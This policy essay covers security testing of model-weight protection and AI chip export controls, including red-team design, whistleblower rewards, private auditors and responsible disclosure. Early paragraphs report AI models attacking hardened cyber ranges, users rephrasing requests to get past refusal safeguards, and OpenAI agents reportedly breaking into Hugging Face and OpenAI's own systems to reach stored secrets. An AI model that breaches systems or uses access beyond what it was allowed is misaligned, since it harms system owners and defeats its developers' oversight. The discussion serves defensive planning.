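The amateur in RAND's classes of attackers has several days and $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If that amateur could obtain the model without its safeguards, money and technical skill would no longer be good measures of the threat. But RAND's stronger attackers also have advantages that a model does not supply, such as a recruited employee or the legal power to intercept communications.

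The conditions of the test also favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI said that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

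Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but its score for evading detection was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51%. Tests of weight security should therefore include the staff who watch for intruders.

Safeguards on public models may keep these abilities from some attackers. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the restrictions on hacking, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still doesn't refuse the other 8.5%, and a determined attacker can rephrase a request. Attackers may soon be able to avoid the safeguards altogether by using open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre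 said open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, and expected models with abilities like Astra's to become openly available during 2027.

Stronger attackers will benefit as well. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that they got further through the attacks when they used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A state can buy far more computing power than an amateur can. Test planners should therefore keep RAND's classes for access and resources, but rescore every technical route on the assumption that the attacker has a capable model.

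A developer's own models can also pose an insider threat. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets. It does not report that they took any weights, but getting login details is often a step towards taking weights. A test plan should therefore include an AI agent with the same permissions as the agents already working inside the company.

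### Developers' claims and outside checks

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how well they protect the weights. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. That possibility is a reason to protect Astra's weights carefully, but it isn't evidence of how well OpenAI protects them. Neither are the refusal rates, which measure what users can get from the model through OpenAI's service.

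Other developers have described their security goals. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its safety framework from the same year, Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A tester can use such statements to decide which attacker to imitate, but not to judge whether the protection works.

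AISI and Irregular are independent of OpenAI, but their published tests examined how well OpenAI's models attack other systems, not how well OpenAI protects its weights. As of December 2026, no outsider appears to have published an account of trying to steal a leading developer's weights, or a decoy, from its working systems. Companies may have commissioned such tests privately. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has reached the security level it claims unless they know how many attempts the testers made, what access they started with and what the results were.

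No public test has established that any developer could stop a determined state from stealing its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about what that would take. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

An ordinary red team cannot establish whether model weights are safe from a state, because it has no employees planted years earlier, no stock of secret software flaws and no power to compel a supplier's help. The organisers can give it those advantages one at a time. They might provide an administrator's account in one run and control of a supplier's software updates in another. If the team can steal a decoy weight file with only one of these advantages, the developer has found a single point of failure. The test would not show how likely a state is to obtain that advantage.

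## Choosing repairs and testing them again

An organisation that finds a single point of failure can strengthen it, reduce how much depends on it, detect its failure sooner, add a second safeguard, or accept the risk.

Strengthening the existing safeguard is usually the quickest repair, because the staff and legal powers are already in place. The Defense Logistics Agency did this after GAO used a fictitious federal agency to deceive its approval office, but later checks still depend on that office. Adding a second safeguard costs more and delays honest users, so it makes most sense where a single failure can't be undone, as when model weights are stolen.

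Reducing dependence limits the loss from a failure but does not make failure less likely. For example, a seller could deliver an order of 50,000 chips in lots of 5,000 and hold each lot until someone had verified the previous one. A fraudulent buyer would then get only 5,000 chips, but honest buyers would wait longer.

Detecting a failure sooner helps when losses build up over time. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, says Huawei obtained over 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC through front companies before analysts exposed the trade in 2024. If the dies were shipped at a steady rate, discovering the trade in half the time would have halved the loss. But an alarm raised after model weights are stolen would come too late to prevent the loss.

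Accepting the risk is reasonable when preventing the loss would be a greater burden than the loss itself. For example, a regime meant to prevent large training runs can tolerate a traveller with two chips in a suitcase. Whoever accepts the risk should have authority over the whole regime and write down what would change the decision.

### When a second safeguard makes things worse

Suppose a seller's customer check lets through 20% of false buyers. The seller could halve that rate by training its staff, or ask the shipping company to run a second check that misses 30%.

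| Repair | Calculation | False buyers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Train the seller's staff | 0.2 / 2 | 10% |
| Add an independent second check | 0.2 × 0.3 | 6% |
| Add a second check with a shared weakness | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 | About 15% |

In the last row, the seller and the shipper set up a joint database of approved buyers to save money. A false buyer has a 10% chance of getting into the database, and if it does, both checks let it through. The seller would have done better to train its staff. The second check is the better choice only if the chance of a false entry is below about 4%.

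The ranking changes if the seller already relied on the database and the 20% covers only its other failures. The original check would then miss 28% of false buyers. Training would reduce this to 19%, and the second check would reduce it to about 15%. Anyone comparing repairs therefore has to find out whether the shared weakness already exists or the repair would introduce it.

### Four proposals for chip exports

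| Proposal | Weak link addressed | New or continued dependence | Who pays | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified distributors and approved shippers | Sellers and carriers that barely check | Whoever grants the approvals | Sellers and carriers | Small resellers |
| Whistleblower rewards | BIS's lack of inside information | BIS's ability to investigate and collect fines | Violators | Employers |
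| More enforcement staff | Too few inspections and investigations | BIS and foreign governments | Taxpayers | Rival claimants on the budget |
| Third-party auditors | Too few inspections | Auditors chosen by the importers they inspect | Importers | Importers and chip companies |

Harithas proposes the first of these as an alternative to blacklisting bad companies. Distributors would have to earn a certificate, and each sale would name an approved carrier and use digital shipping documents. Carriers would report to BIS every month on shipments that had not arrived within two to four weeks, so BIS would know where to make spot checks. The number of authorised sellers is small enough for this. Japan, where Nvidia has its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region, had only 18 official distributors, authorised server makers and authorised resellers in 2024. Smaller resellers often cannot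 afford good screening tools, so certification might push them out of the business.

Certification would do less to stop a dishonest insider, because an established company such as Super Micro would probably have qualified. The carrier would also have had no missing consignment to report, because the alleged front company received its servers before anyone repacked them for China.

An approval scheme also lasts only as long as the government supports it. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created one for trusted foreign data centres in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved centres had to keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year, the kind of records an inspector needs. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme, according to Holland & Knight, but exempted sales among certain preapproved entities from a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

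### Paying people to report violations

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fine when their information leads to a penalty of more than $1 million. Under the Act, an informant could have received between $25 million and $76 million from Applied Materials' $252 million settlement.

In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to prevent chip smuggling into China and sent it to the House, as the Office of Sen. Mark Warner announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill would bar employers from dismissing or harassing staff for lawful reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days.

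The model is a whistleblower reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Grunewald (2025) calculates in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that the programme has contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, but nobody knows how much the SEC would have collected without paying rewards. IAPS also cites an anonymous tip that led Singaporean police to arrest three people over $390 million worth of servers in 2025. The case shows that insiders will talk, but because the informant came forward before BIS offered any reward, it doesn't show that rewards are necessary.

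Rewards work only if BIS can collect a fine. Grunewald concedes that small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may be beyond its reach or unable to pay, which leaves their employees little to gain from reporting. Employers have complained that earlier programmes might lead staff to exaggerate, or to go to the government before telling the company. Grunewald replies that the SEC requires reports under oath and bans people who file frivolous ones. According to IAPS, three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had first tried to report the problem internally. IAPS also says the fines should pay only for rewards and the programme's core work, because BIS would have a reason to seek unjust penalties if it could spend the money on enforcement generally.

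Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty. These lawsuits would be a more independent safeguard, because they could start even if BIS did nothing. Their legal basis is uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled such lawsuits unconstitutional in 2024, though the US government urged an appeals court to overturn that ruling.

### More inspectors, public or private

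In January 2026 the House passed a bill that gave BIS $235 million, an increase of $44 million, according to Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026). The White House had asked for $313 million. Grunewald and Fist argue that better-funded enforcement would probably pay for itself in fines. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $450 million, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave BIS short.

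New officers would strengthen an existing safeguard without adding an independent one, because they would work from the same Entity List and need the same foreign permission to inspect. But the other three proposals also need BIS staff to approve distributors, follow up on tips or supervise auditors, so all four could fail together if BIS has too few people.

Using private auditors would require the fewest officials per inspection. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit audit firms and approve their plans, while importers hire and pay the firms. He estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if larger sites received more visits. BIS would need six to 14 people to run the programme.

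Grunewald estimates that audits would cost $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each, which seems low for sending a specialist to a foreign data centre. But even at ten times that estimate, audits would cost only 0.05% of the chips' price a year, so cost is a poor reason to reject them.

The auditors' independence is more doubtful, because importers would choose and pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did. BIS could penalise an audit firm that did not follow its audit plan, but a lenient firm could make every planned visit and still avoid awkward questions. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on importers would give them less reason to be lenient.

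Auditors also need evidence that does not come from the company. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are statements companies make about themselves. Avellar and Grunewald recount an allegation that one defendant in the Super Micro case posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. They want companies to name their representatives in advance so inspectors can check credentials. A dishonest company could name the impostor as a representative, so inspectors should also call the law firm.

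Chip companies already do some auditing. EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, an industry account, says they regularly audit distributors' sales data. But HSGAC's *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a Senate committee staff report, found that none of four large chip companies audited all its distributors for export controls every year. Both can be true, because regular audits could happen less than once a year or cover only some distributors.

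Compulsory audits would probably meet the same resistance as other proposed controls. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reported industry warnings that measures before Congress, especially chip tracking, would discourage export deals and help Chinese competitors. Support for the repairs is also not fully independent, because Erich Grunewald helped write the auditor proposal, the CNAS recommendations and the study of near-term checks. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

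### When smugglers change routes

A repair that closes one smuggling route completely may reduce total smuggling by much less, because smugglers can use other routes. Suppose smugglers move 100,000 chips a year, 60,000 of them through one country. If the regulator closes that route and smugglers shift half of its trade elsewhere, the total falls to 70,000. This is a 30% reduction, but an official who counted only the closed route would report a 100% reduction.

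High profits encourage smugglers to look for another route. In a hypothetical case from Harithas, a smuggler buys an H100 for $40,000 and sells it for $120,000. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even if customs officers seize two of every three chips:

120,000 × (1/3) − 40,000 = 0

Seizures alone would therefore have to be very frequent to make such a trade unprofitable, but the risk of prison may deter a smuggler who could easily afford to lose the goods.

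Prices can help show whether a repair has reduced the total number of chips reaching China. If it has, the black-market price should rise relative to the official price, but it should change much less if smugglers have only switched routes. Prices also change when demand shifts or a better chip appears, so they are only supporting evidence.

Regulators can try to follow the trade, as BIS did when it singled out five countries in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for other countries that tolerate evasion. The department could respond with import restrictions or blacklistings, but the chips may already have moved by then. BIS could spot a shift sooner by recording chip imports in neighbouring countries before each new rule takes effect.

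Chinese buyers can also switch to domestic chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the strongest argument against tighter limits is that Huawei gains from a protected home market. A regulator that wants to limit China's computing power should therefore count smuggled, rented and domestic chips together.

### Reporting a flaw without teaching it

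A findings report should state what the testers tried to defeat, how many attempts they made, what help they had and which safeguards failed. It should also name one person responsible for the repair and set a budget and date for it.

| Reader | What to provide |
|---|---|
| The people making the repair and the retest team | Full steps, logs and copies of any false documents |
| Other organisations with the same weakness | How to check whether they are exposed, and a temporary fix |
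| The regulator or oversight committee | Consequences, repair plan, cost and missed deadlines |
| The public | What kind of safeguard failed and why, the number of attempts, and whether a retest has succeeded |

For example, the public version could say that a seller accepted a lease without contacting the landlord, but it should not reproduce the forged lease. A gap in a law is harder to describe safely, because readers may be able to exploit it with only a lawyer's help. The tester should tell the regulator first and agree on a publication date with it. Software researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Rewriting a regulation may take longer, but companies' lawyers are reading the same text, so a long delay may hide the gap from the public more than from those already using it.

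The deadline for a repair should depend on how quickly the weakness could lead to a loss. An administrator's stolen password needs replacing within hours. If a repair requires new inspectors, the organisation needs a temporary measure, such as pausing large orders, until it can hire them.

### Retesting, and how findings get lost

The organisation should retest a repair before declaring the problem solved. A different team should run the retest with a new cover story, because staff may have learned to recognise only the old one. The organisation should then test again at fixed intervals and whenever it changes an important supplier, system or rule.

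A short retest can easily mislead. If training had done nothing and the seller's check still missed 20% of false buyers, it would still catch all ten in a ten-attempt test about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Testers would need roughly 90 attempts to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate had fallen to 10%. A shared weakness is easier to test, because testers can put one false buyer in the database and see whether both checks let it through.

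If no one is responsible for fixing a weakness, it may never be fixed. GAO's 2009 test produced no formal recommendations, and 15 years later Hsu used the same gap to buy Nvidia chips. A repair can also fail for lack of money. A plan that relied on the $313 million requested for BIS would have been $78 million short under the House bill.

Enforcers can require further checks. BIS made Applied Materials agree to several audits of its export compliance programme and to annual certifications. The audits are more useful, since a certification is the company's own statement.

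Government agencies need the same pressure. A Commerce audit found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up, as Salehi explains in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026). GAO had criticised Commerce's checks abroad more than 20 years earlier. Salehi says agencies often respond to such findings by tightening enforcement, and she advises exporters to prepare their records. Better records would help inspectors, but BIS would still have to make the visits.
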